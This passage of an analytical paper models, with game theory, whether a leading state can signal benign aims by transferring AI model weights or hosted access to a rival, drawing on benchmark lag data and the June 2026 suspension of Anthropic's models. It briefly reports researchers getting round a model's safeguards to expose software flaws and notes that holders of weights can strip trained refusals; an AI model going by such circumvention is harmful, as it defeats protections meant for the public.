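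The result also depends on the leader having some chance of success when opposed. The following table shows what a hegemony-seeking leader does in four cases, with V at 100, c at 10 and s at 4. If a transfer leaves the leader's lead intact, how much it gave up does not affect its later choice.

| What the leader gives | Chance after giving it (p1) | Chance under opposition (q) | Payoff if it refuses | Payoff if it gives | Choice |
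|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive gift | 50% | 0% | −10 | 46 | Gives |
| Expensive gift | 50% | 30% | 20 | 46 | Gives |
| AI transfer | 20% | 0% | −10 | 16 | Gives |
| AI transfer | 20% | 30% | 20 | 16 | Refuses |

When q is zero, a hegemony-seeking leader that refuses the transfer gains nothing and still faces opposition. It therefore refuses only if s is at least c + p1V, while a benign leader makes the transfer only if s is at most c. Both conditions cannot hold if the transfer leaves any chance of dominance. A sunk cost leaves the prize intact and certain, so p1 is 1 and the smallest s at which a hegemony-seeking leader refuses is V + c, exactly as Patell and Guest find. Their result is the special case of the two inequalities in which opposition always succeeds and the signal does not reduce the prize.

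There can also be an equilibrium in which neither type of leader transfers anything and the rival learns nothing about which type it faces. In the base case, opposition cuts the risk from a hegemony-seeking leader by 20 points, so a rival with no new information opposes only if it thinks the chance of facing such a leader is above 6 in 20, or 30%. If its suspicion is lower and it doesn't expect transfers, it leaves the leader alone anyway, so neither type has a reason to give anything up. A benign leader needs a transfer only when its rival is suspicious enough to act, or expects a transfer and takes its absence as a bad sign.

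When suspicion is above 30%, a transfer can be persuasive even if nobody expected it. Suppose that no leader has ever offered one and that the rival opposes every leader. A hegemony-seeking leader already gets 20 and could get at most 16 by making the transfer. A benign leader gets −10 and could improve to −4. A rival that works this out will conclude that only a benign leader could have hoped to gain from the offer. Game theorists call this reasoning the intuitive criterion, and it would be difficult for a frightened government to follow.

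Separation ends the conflict between a benign leader and a rival that would have opposed it by mistake. It does not bring peace in every case, because a hegemony-seeking leader reveals itself by refusing to transfer AI capability, and its rival then opposes it with more confidence than before.

### How strong the opposition must be

Whether AI transfers can reveal aims therefore depends partly on how well a rival could stop the leader if no transfer were made. Patell and Guest assume that a preventive war ends the leader's bid for dominance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to think that opposition might be less effective. They argue that eliminating a rival's AI programme may not be feasible and that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. A rival could bomb data centres, but the United States and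 China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical.

If so, opposition would mostly mean faster racing, sabotage and economic pressure, which would slow the leader without stopping it. A hegemony-seeking leader could still hope to succeed, so it would have something to lose by giving its advantage away. But Rendall and colleagues also think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

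In the base case, a transfer can separate the types only if q is at least 26% and below 44%. Below 26%, a hegemony-seeking leader has too little chance against opposition to refuse. At 44% or above, opposition reduces the rival's risk by less than the 6 units the rival loses by opposing, so the rival does not oppose.

The limits assume that opposition always costs the leader 10, but more effective kinds of opposition will usually cost it more. Suppose the rival would respond to a refusal by going to war, which would cost the leader 60 and leave it a 5% chance of dominance. A hegemony-seeking leader would then get −55 by refusing. It would rather make a transfer that ended its chance of dominance, as long as the transfer itself still cost it only 4. A benign leader would make the same transfer, so the rival would learn nothing from it. A rival that threatens war may therefore get larger transfers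 than one that threatens sabotage, but it will learn less about the leader from them.

If opposition would be moderate now but violent later, when AI systems are visibly close to giving one state a decisive advantage, an early transfer is better evidence of the leader's aims than the same transfer made under threat of war. A hegemony-seeking leader can refuse an early transfer and risk the opposition, but later it may have no better option than to comply.

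A rival can also make imitation less attractive by rewarding transfers only partly. Yoder reports models in which a declining state adopts limited containment whatever the rising state does. A hostile state then gains less from pretending to be benign, because it will meet some opposition anyway.

Suppose the transfer in the base case is slightly too small and leaves the leader a 25% chance of dominance. A hegemony-seeking leader gets 21 by imitating a benign one and 20 by refusing, so it imitates. If the rival continues mild opposition after the transfer, which lowers the leader's payoff by 2 and its chance of dominance by another 5 percentage points, imitating yields only 14 and the leader refuses. A benign leader now loses 6 by making the transfer, which is still better than losing 10 by refusing. But the rival has no reason to continue its opposition once the transfer has convinced it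 that the leader is benign. The mild opposition therefore separates the two types only if the leader expects it to continue anyway, perhaps because the rival has already committed money and forces to it.

### Revealing a type and removing an ability

A transfer can make a rival safer without revealing whether the leader is benign. Suppose that opposition would certainly stop the leader, so q is zero, and that the transfer would remove its chance of dominance, so p1 is also zero. A hegemony-seeking leader then loses 4 by making the transfer and 10 by refusing, exactly as a benign leader does, so both make it. The rival is as suspicious as before, but it is safer because the leader could not dominate it even if it wanted to.

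According to Martin (2010) in *International Institutions*, scholars of international relations often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them. A commitment limits what a state will do later, and a signal shows what it wants. An AI transfer can do either, so the two are easy to confuse again. If a leader would still have a 30% chance of dominance if rivals opposed it, a transfer that removed that whole chance would separate benign leaders from hegemony-seeking ones, because a hegemony-seeking leader would refuse to make it. To know what a transfer shows, the rival has to consider what a hostile leader in the same position would have done, which it can't work out from the size of the transfer alone.

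A transfer that only reduces the leader's chance of domination can also stop a rival from opposing it, even if the rival remains just as suspicious. Suppose again that opposition would certainly succeed, and that the rival sees a 25% chance that the leader seeks hegemony. Without a transfer, a hegemony-seeking leader has a 50% chance of domination, so the overall risk is 12.5%. The rival would gain 12.5 by removing that risk and lose 6 by opposing, so it opposes. If both types of leader make a transfer that lowers a hegemony-seeking leader's chance to 20%, the overall risk falls to 5%. The rival would then gain only 5 by opposing and still lose 6, so it doesn't oppose, even though it still sees a 25% chance that the leader seeks hegemony.

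*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) supports this second way of keeping the peace. It models two states that divide a territory in two successive periods and know everything about each other's aims and strength. If one state is about to become much stronger, the other may attack at once, because the rising state can't commit itself to modest demands later. But if the states can also bargain over the resources that decide who would win a war, war never occurs in equilibrium, however large or rapid the shift in power. The rising state gives up enough capability now to keep its later demands within limits that the declining state can accept. Trust plays no part in this result because each state already knows the other's aims and strength.

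One of his historical examples is the eighteenth-century French navy. Choiseul, France's foreign minister, limited its reconstruction to about two-thirds the size of the British fleet to avoid alarming Britain into a preventive attack. As long as Britain could see that the French fleet was smaller, it did not need to believe that France had become friendly.

Chadefaux also explains why bargaining over power can fail, and several of his reasons apply to AI:

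- States cannot hand over some capabilities, such as experience, training and knowledge. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because a state can adjust its material resources to make up for it.
- Capabilities may come in lumps. A state's first nuclear weapon changes the balance all at once, so the only available concession may be either too small to satisfy the rival or so large that the giver is now in danger.
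- The same resource may produce both wealth and power. A state may refuse to give up economic growth merely to reassure a neighbour, and Chadefaux shows that war can then break out if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one does.

The overlap between wealth and power is most troublesome for AI, because a model that can run factories and laboratories can also help to design weapons. A leader therefore cannot easily share the military part of its advantage and keep the economic part. But AI also differs from the resources in Chadefaux's model in a way that favours the leader. In that model, states divide a fixed stock, so whatever one gains the other loses. A leader that hands over a copy of its AI's weights keeps the original, and its chance of dominance falls only to the extent that the rival's new strength holds it back.

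Patell and Guest discuss a way to remove the ability to dominate without a transfer. Under what they call a foreclosure guarantee, AI systems would be built to lack dangerous capabilities or to reliably refuse to use them against other countries. A rival confident that this guarantee was in place would be completely reassured. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and even a harmless system might help invent weapons that could be used without it, or help build a successor without the guarantee. A transfer avoids some of these problems because it strengthens the rival instead of restraining the leader, so the rival does not depend on American systems behaving as promised.

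The rival is safer if the leader loses its ability to dominate, because the rival is then protected even if it has misjudged the leader. But a hegemony-seeking leader will give up that ability only if the rival could otherwise stop it. A rival too weak to do so can't count on such a leader to agree, though it may learn the leader's aims from the refusal.

### Where the assumptions matter

The two inequalities describe only the ends of the scale, a leader that values dominance at 100 and one that does not value it at all. In the base case, a leader does better by refusing the transfer only if it values dominance at more than 60. A leader that values it at 40, for instance, gets 2 by refusing and 4 by making the transfer, so it makes the transfer even though it would still exploit a decisive advantage if it gained one. The transfer therefore rules out the most ambitious leaders but does not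 prove that the sender is benign.

This agrees with Yoder's finding that the greediest states reveal their aims while more moderate ones hide them. In Kydd's game, by contrast, a larger future prize makes imitation more tempting. A larger AI transfer would expose more of the moderately greedy leaders. If it eliminated the leader's chance of dominance, at the same cost of 4, every leader that valued dominance at more than 20 would refuse it.

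The inequalities also assume that the leader's aims stay fixed until the advantage arrives, although a change of government could bring a different type to power. They also assume that every leader suffers the same loss from opposition. A hegemony-seeking government might mind an arms race less, perhaps because it wanted the weapons anyway. If it lost 5 from opposition instead of 10, refusing would yield 25 instead of 20, and the types would separate more easily.

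Finally, the rival must be able to see what the leader has given and what it has kept. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses "fakeability" to mean how easily someone can send a signal without performing the act it stands for. A hegemony-seeking leader could present an ageing model as its best one. If the rival believed the transfer had cut the leader's chance of dominance to 20%, when it was still 40%, imitation would yield 36 and refusal 20. A rival that knows this could happen will also doubt a benign leader's honest transfers.

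The rival can test a model it has received, but it cannot learn from those tests whether the leader has a better one. Patell and Guest face the same problem with foreclosure guarantees, because a rival would have to be sure that no powerful system existed without its knowledge. They suggest that this might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States to rule out secret data centres.

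*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the effect of such secrecy on competing AI firms that try to limit the pace of development together. In the model, rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rivals respond, and the more it gains by breaking the arrangement. A hegemony-seeking state could use a similar delay to hand over its current model while secretly finishing a much stronger one.

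The leader may be less able to hide its progress than this suggests. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American AI development closely and doubts that American security will be good enough to prevent it. A well-informed rival would be hard to fool with an old model. But the review also notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. The Chinese government might therefore know exactly which models the United States had kept back and still misjudge how much of a lead those models provided.

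## The size of the lead

The size of a leader's lead affects both how much its rival fears it and whether any transfer can separate a benign leader from a hegemony-seeking one. It affects separation because it changes all three of the leader's chances of decisive advantage: p0 if the rival leaves it alone, q if the rival opposes it, and p1 after a transfer. In the base case, where V = 100, c = 10 and s = 4, a hegemony-seeking leader refuses to make the transfer only if q exceeds p1 by at least 6 percentage points.

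### Three illustrative leads

The figures below are invented, apart from the middling lead, which is the base case again. The payoffs are those of a hegemony-seeking leader.

| Lead | p0 | q | p1 | Payoff if it refuses | Payoff if it gives | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 5% | 2% | −5 | −2 | Gives |
| Middling | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20 | 16 | Refuses |
| Very large, old model handed over | 90% | 85% | 88% | 75 | 84 | Gives |

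A leader that is barely ahead has little chance of dominance whatever it does. If a hegemony-seeking leader refused the transfer, its chance would be 3 percentage points higher, which is worth 3 units, but it would lose 10 units to opposition instead of 4 to the transfer. It therefore imitates a benign leader and makes the transfer. It would do so even if the transfer ended its chance of dominance, as long as it still lost only 4 units, because refusing would leave it with just a 5% chance, worth 5 units, once others opposed it.

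The rival also has no reason to oppose such a leader. Even if it knew the leader was hostile, opposing it would lower the rival's risk by only 5 points, so the rival would gain 5 units and lose 6. Neither type of leader therefore needs to offer the rival anything.

At the medium lead, the two types separate, as in the base case, because opposing the leader is worthwhile for the rival, but a hegemony-seeking leader still has a high enough chance of success to make seeking hegemony worthwhile.

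With a very large lead, handing over an old model barely reduces the leader's chance of dominance. A hegemony-seeking leader loses 2 percentage points and 4 units by transferring it, and 5 percentage points and 10 units by refusing, so it transfers the model. Handing over its newest model would be more informative but would also hurt the leader more. Suppose this lowered p1 to 60% and raised s to 15, because the rival could turn such a capable model against the leader. A hegemony-seeking leader would get 45 by transferring and 75 by refusing, so it would refuse. A benign leader would also refuse, since it would lose 15 by transferring and only 10 from the opposition it would face by refusing.

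Separation is therefore most likely when the rival can reduce the lead but not eliminate it. If the lead is too small, a hegemony-seeking leader that faces opposition has too little chance of success for fighting to be worthwhile. If the lead is too large, opposition achieves too little to be worth the effort, and a leader that expects no opposition has no need to reassure anyone. The range between these extremes may be narrow, and a leader whose advantage was growing quickly might pass through it in a few months.

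### A bargain that depends on the gap

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, also find that a medium-sized gap can be best, though they study how sharing technology could stop a race, not what sharing reveals about the sender. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the Centre for the Governance of AI's page for it lists no journal version. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

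In the model, two states accumulate units of basic AI knowledge, and one starts ahead. Every period follows the same sequence:

1. Each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 unit, has a fixed chance of producing a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states.
2. Both states see who has made a discovery and whether anyone has caused an accident.
3. They learn whether a discovery has produced "transformative AI", a breakthrough that lies at an unknown level of knowledge. If it has, the race is over. The winner gains a benefit in every later period, and the loser pays a cost.
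4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

Basic knowledge is also valuable during the race. If only the leader has a unit of it, the leader gets its whole value, and if both states have it, they get half each. The leader therefore gives up some value by sharing, even if it never loses the race.

States that ignore each other's past behaviour race, but states that respond to it can strike a bargain. The laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older unit of knowledge whenever it discovers a new one, so the gap stays constant. If the leader withholds a unit or the laggard resumes research, the bargain ends for good and the race begins, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger. Under the bargain, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer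 accidents.

Stafford and Trager find that when basic knowledge is not very valuable, the bargain is easiest if the laggard is far behind. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. A distant laggard then accepts the bargain, or gives up research even if the leader shares nothing. When basic knowledge is more valuable, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, and a Goldilocks effect can appear, in which only a middling gap allows a bargain, but if basic knowledge is too valuable, no bargain is possible at any gap.

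In the worked example of the Goldilocks effect, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of bringing transformative AI. A unit of basic knowledge is worth 0.9 per period. The payoff is 1 per period for winning the race and −4 for losing it. Both states value each period's payoffs at 95% of the previous period's.

These figures imply that the laggard always wants to do research. Each unit it catches up on brings it 0.45 in every later period, worth about 8.5 today, so a 40% chance of a discovery is worth about 3.4. Research costs it only 1.25, including an expected accident loss of 0.25. What each side does about the bargain depends on the gap:

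- At a gap of 1, the laggard defects, because it has a good enough chance of winning the race.
- At a gap of 2, both sides keep the bargain.
- At a gap of 3 or more, the leader defects, because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

If the harm from losing the race is 1 instead of 4, the bargain fails whatever the size of the lead. The laggard would accept it even when close behind, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share anything. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, because a leader with more to lose will give up more for certain victory.

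Stafford and Trager also explain why paying the laggard to stay out of the race may not work. Payments let the gap grow, and once the laggard is too far behind to race effectively, the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the bargain. Stafford and Trager mention hosted access as another form of compensation, since it lets the laggard use a model without learning how to build one.

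Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several countries could build nuclear weapons within a decade, and some of these countries objected to the first American and Soviet draft. The superpowers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see a Goldilocks effect in this, because the countries were close enough to worry the superpowers but far enough behind to accept a deal. They acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty was such a bargain, and that some studies link civilian nuclear assistance to more weapons programmes.

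This bargain doesn't reveal the leader's aims, because both states already know each other's payoffs. It wouldn't signal those aims even if the leader's type were hidden. A leader that shares technology is certain to reach transformative AI first, so if arriving first brought decisive advantage, the bargain would raise p1 to 100%, and a hegemony-seeking leader would be at least as eager to make it as a benign one. To separate the types, a transfer has to bring p1 below q, but this bargain requires the laggard to concede the race to a state it may fear.

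The result that a leader shares only while the laggard can still hurt it does carry over, and it also explains why a very large lead prevents separation in the illustrative cases. At small leads, the causes of failure differ. In Stafford and Trager's example the laggard is too hopeful to stop racing, while in the signalling case a hegemony-seeking leader has too little to lose by making the transfer. Their model therefore does not confirm that medium-sized leads are best for signalling.

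### How far behind the rival is

Testers can measure how long after the leading American models a Chinese model or an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download, reaches the same performance, though nobody can measure a state's chance of decisive advantage. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis and finds the first day that a public closed model reached it. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimates each model's ability from which test tasks it gets right. It used this method on two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model from June.

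Other estimates come from *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's collection of its own measurements, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All the models in the table are Chinese except Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

| Source | Date (2026) | What it compared with leading closed models | Lag |
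|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
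| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | Amazon Ergo, overall | 177 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI, which included some private tests, found a lag of about eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

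The size of the lead also depends on when it is measured. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and three other leading closed models scored 53. Six weeks later, after new closed models had come out, Kimi was about 11 to 12 points behind the best of them, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Raschka's lag, which was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

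The gap has narrowed unevenly. On tests that SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, rescaled so that the best result of each period counts as 100, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o. According to the forum analysis, the gap was smallest at about that time, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in early 2026. On cyber skills, by contrast, UK AISI found that the lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

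### What months of lag leave out

If recent trends continue, a rival with a four-month lag might match today's leading models in four months. The lag does not measure how much the leader could do in that time. A four-month lead would make the leader about 26% stronger than its rival if the relevant capability doubled every year, but 16 times as strong if it doubled every month.

Patell and Guest note that a small initial lead in AI might compound into a much larger one. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a few months just before a breakthrough could matter far more than a few months now. But a rival may believe that it will eventually catch up, in which case it needs reassurance only until then.

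A lead of only months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI's estimates imply that GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in its May evaluation, would solve about 93% of tasks so hard that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve only half. The four-month lag reported by Epoch AI corresponds to roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A model's average score across many skills may be a poor guide to the few that could decide a conflict. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) asked models to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, on 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and all 32 in one of ten attempts. The most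 capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so neither result shows what the models could do against a military target.

A state's strength in AI also depends on how many copies of a model it can run and what it uses them for. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, so a state with a weaker model might make up part of the difference by using it more. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Tests of the most capable models would not measure much of that progress.

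The lag may also depend on what the leader allows. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. Developers can extract capabilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If the committee is right, the United States could widen its lead by cutting off this access, and the measured lag understates its advantage. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But while extraction continues, an official transfer of a public model would give China little it could not get anyway, so p1 would stay close to p0.

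Whether the rival opposes the leader depends on how large it thinks the lead is. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. A government that believed this figure might see little reason to fear the leader or to credit it for sharing AI capability.

The measured lags fit a small or moderate lead better than a very large one. To tell whether the lead is small or moderate, we would need to know how quickly a lead of several months could compound, which benchmarks cannot measure. These figures also leave out models that a laboratory or government has kept secret.

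### Stronger models in reserve

Raschka warns that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he compares before their public ones did. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro also uses only publicly released models. CAISI's July assessment included Mythos Preview, from the Mythos line that Anthropic reserves for selected organisations, so it gives some idea of how much a restricted model can change the measured lead. On the browser-attack test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. GLM-5.2 was therefore 19 points behind the best public model in the comparison and 36 points behind the restricted one. On CAISI's other cyber test, however, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview.

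If a leader hands over its best public model but keeps a much stronger one, it barely lowers p1, and the rival cannot tell from the transfer that a stronger model exists. Keeping a model back does not prove hostile aims, since a laboratory may not have finished testing it.

Stafford and Trager are not very worried about secrecy. In one extension of their model, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one unit of knowledge at a time on a fixed schedule. This bargain can still hold, because the laggard only needs to check that each delivery arrives. They also argue that to hide its progress, a leader usually has to forgo selling products based on it, and that a laggard that keeps the bargain has conceded transformative AI to the leader anyway.

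That reasoning does not help a rival that fears domination. Such a rival worries about the leader having transformative AI, and the leader could use a hidden model inside its laboratories to build a stronger one without selling anything. On-time deliveries would show that the leader was keeping its promise, but not how far ahead it remained.

Verification would therefore have to cover what the leader still has as well as what it has given away. In the base case, the rival would need evidence that the leader's remaining chance of dominance was no higher than 24%. It would also need to know that the leader did not have a much stronger model, either finished or in training. A laboratory could have trained such a model last year and stored its weights on a few drives, so inspectors would need records of how the leader had used its large computing facilities in the past, as well as access to them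 today. They would also need confidence that they knew about all of these facilities. Because transferred weights lose value as newer models appear, inspectors would also need to know how soon the leader's next training run could restore its lead.

One way Stafford and Trager suggest defining a fair share is for the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date. This would make a breach somewhat easier for the rival to detect, because any sign of an older result it had not received would reveal one. For the transfer to separate the types, though, the date would have to be recent enough to bring p1 well below q. Opening records and laboratories would also expose other secrets, which would make the transfer less attractive to a benign leader.

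The proof that a leader has no hidden model need not be perfect. Suppose the rival in the base case thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader seeks hegemony. If a hegemony-seeking leader has a hidden model that keeps its chance of dominance at 45% after the transfer, it gets 41 by imitating a benign leader and 20 by refusing, so it imitates. Without a hidden model it refuses, as before. If opposition would still cut a hegemony-seeking leader's chance by 20 points, the rival opposes only when its suspicion is above 30%. If the rival thinks half of hegemony-seeking leaders would have a hidden model, seeing the transfer lowers its suspicion from 40% to 25%, and it doesn't oppose the leader. If it thinks three quarters would, its suspicion falls only to 33%, and it opposes the leader despite the transfer. To prevent this, inspections would have to convince the rival that the share of hegemony-seeking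 leaders with a hidden model is below about 64%.

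## Model weights, hosted access and computing power: what can be taken back

A hegemony-seeking leader that could undo a transfer would have little reason to refuse it. It could hand over the capability, benefit from its rival's trust for some years and take it back when dominance came within reach. Whether the types separate therefore depends on p1, the leader's chance of dominance, at that later time. Only some forms of AI transfer would still reduce that chance by then.

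### Hosted access

Hosted access is the easiest transfer to undo, since the sender only has to stop answering the rival's requests. Suppose the United States gave China full use of its strongest model, and this limited a hegemony-seeking leader's chance of dominance to 20% while the access lasted. If the leader could end the access at any time, its real chance would still be close to 50%. In the base case, it would get 50 − 4 = 46 by imitating a benign leader and 20 by refusing, so it would grant the access, which means hosted access alone does not separate the types, however good the model is.

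Cutting off the rival would also warn it, but the warning helps only if the rival can still act on it. Suppose opposition at this late stage lowered the leader's payoff by 5 and its chance of dominance to 40%. Imitation would then yield 40 − 4 − 5 = 31, still more than 20. Imitation would stop being worthwhile only if late opposition cut the leader's chance to 29%, about as far as early opposition does. A rival that had relied on the hosted model instead of building its own probably could not do that.

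The rival does keep whatever it made with the model while it had access. It can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that the White House accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this with millions of queries. The rival can also use the model to find and fix flaws in its own military networks, and it would keep those repairs. Anthropic's Mythos found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in its first month of testing. Long access to a strong model would therefore lower p1 somewhat. But to separate the types, it would have to lower p1 to 24%, and a leader that saw its chance falling that far could end the access sooner.

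Armed forces have good reason not to depend on a model that someone else can switch off. According to The Next Web, a memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026 requires vendors to get government approval before they disable or modify an AI system on which American forces rely. If the Pentagon will not take that risk with American companies, China's generals are unlikely to take it with Washington. They would keep a hosted American model out of the systems that matter most in a war, which are the ones where it would have lowered p1.

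### The withdrawal of June 2026

The American government has already shown how quickly access can end. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a government order to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), the shutdown came within hours of the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

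The law did little to slow the order. The Commerce Department had not published its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used a kind of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. He says the order was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and he doubts that remote use of a model is an "export" under the existing rules. The government may not need a formal order to restrict access. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

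None of this was a transfer to a rival, so it shows how quickly access can end but is not evidence of American aims. It suggests, though, that a rival would struggle to interpret a cut-off. The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Every other model that Anthropic tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the flaw in the safeguards grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. An American company and its government disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. A foreign government that lost access in the same way could hardly tell whether the cut-off was a precaution or a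 first step towards domination, and a hegemony-seeking leader could use a real security flaw as an excuse.

The terms on which access might end are also unclear. The administration has since built what amounts to a licensing system, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). In October the administration had still not published the framework, and one open question was whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

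Before the government lifted the controls altogether, it let a list of named organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes. A leading power could likewise restore access for its allies while keeping its rival cut off.

In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) concludes, more reassuringly, that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. That is plausible, but it does not make hosted access a better signal. If the rival can easily replace the model, losing access does it little harm, but for the same reason the access did little to lower p1.

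### Weights that the sender cannot recall

Once a rival has copied a model's weights, the sender cannot delete them. The Biden administration briefly put weights on the export control list, but such controls can only prevent a transfer, not undo it. With hosted access, the sender sees the rival's requests and can block some of them. A rival that holds the weights can use the model in private. It can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, as Patell and Guest note, and use it for military work.

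Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a leading country could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its best model. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, conclude that if the United States and China always shared their best models, neither could gain a decisive military advantage from having the best AI. The argument depends on continued sharing, because a shared model stops being the best once a better one is built.

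Nobody has measured how fast weights lose their strategic value, but the lag between American and Chinese models gives a rough idea. If China's own models trail by three to eight months, a model handed over today gives China something it would otherwise have built itself within that time. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* offers indirect evidence that the value fades quickly. It reports that experts soon realised other companies, some of them Chinese, had or would soon have capabilities similar to those of the restricted Mythos model.

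The effect of ageing on the base case depends on when the contest for dominance comes. Suppose that handing over the weights cuts the leader's chance by 30 points at first, and that this effect halves every six months:

| Time from the transfer to the contest | Points still cut | p1 | Payoff if it gives | Payoff if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26.7 | 23.3% | 19.3 | 20 | Refuses |
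| 6 months | 15 | 35% | 31 | 20 | Gives |
| 12 months | 7.5 | 42.5% | 38.5 | 20 | Gives |

With these invented figures, a single transfer of weights distinguishes a benign leader from a hegemony-seeking one only if it happens about five weeks or less before the contest, because weights transferred earlier go out of date. But by then the rival may be threatening war, and a hegemony-seeking leader might also transfer the weights out of fear.

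Permanent possession lowers p1 for longer if the rival gets a lasting benefit from the model. The clearest case is a model that can do AI research. If the rival uses it to build a successor, and the successor to build another, its early gain carries into each generation and may grow. Another case is a task with a fixed standard of success. If a model were good enough to show the rival how to keep its nuclear missiles hidden, the leader's next model would not necessarily find them. In both cases the leader gives up part of its advantage for good, so a hegemony-seeking leader has more reason to refuse the transfer.

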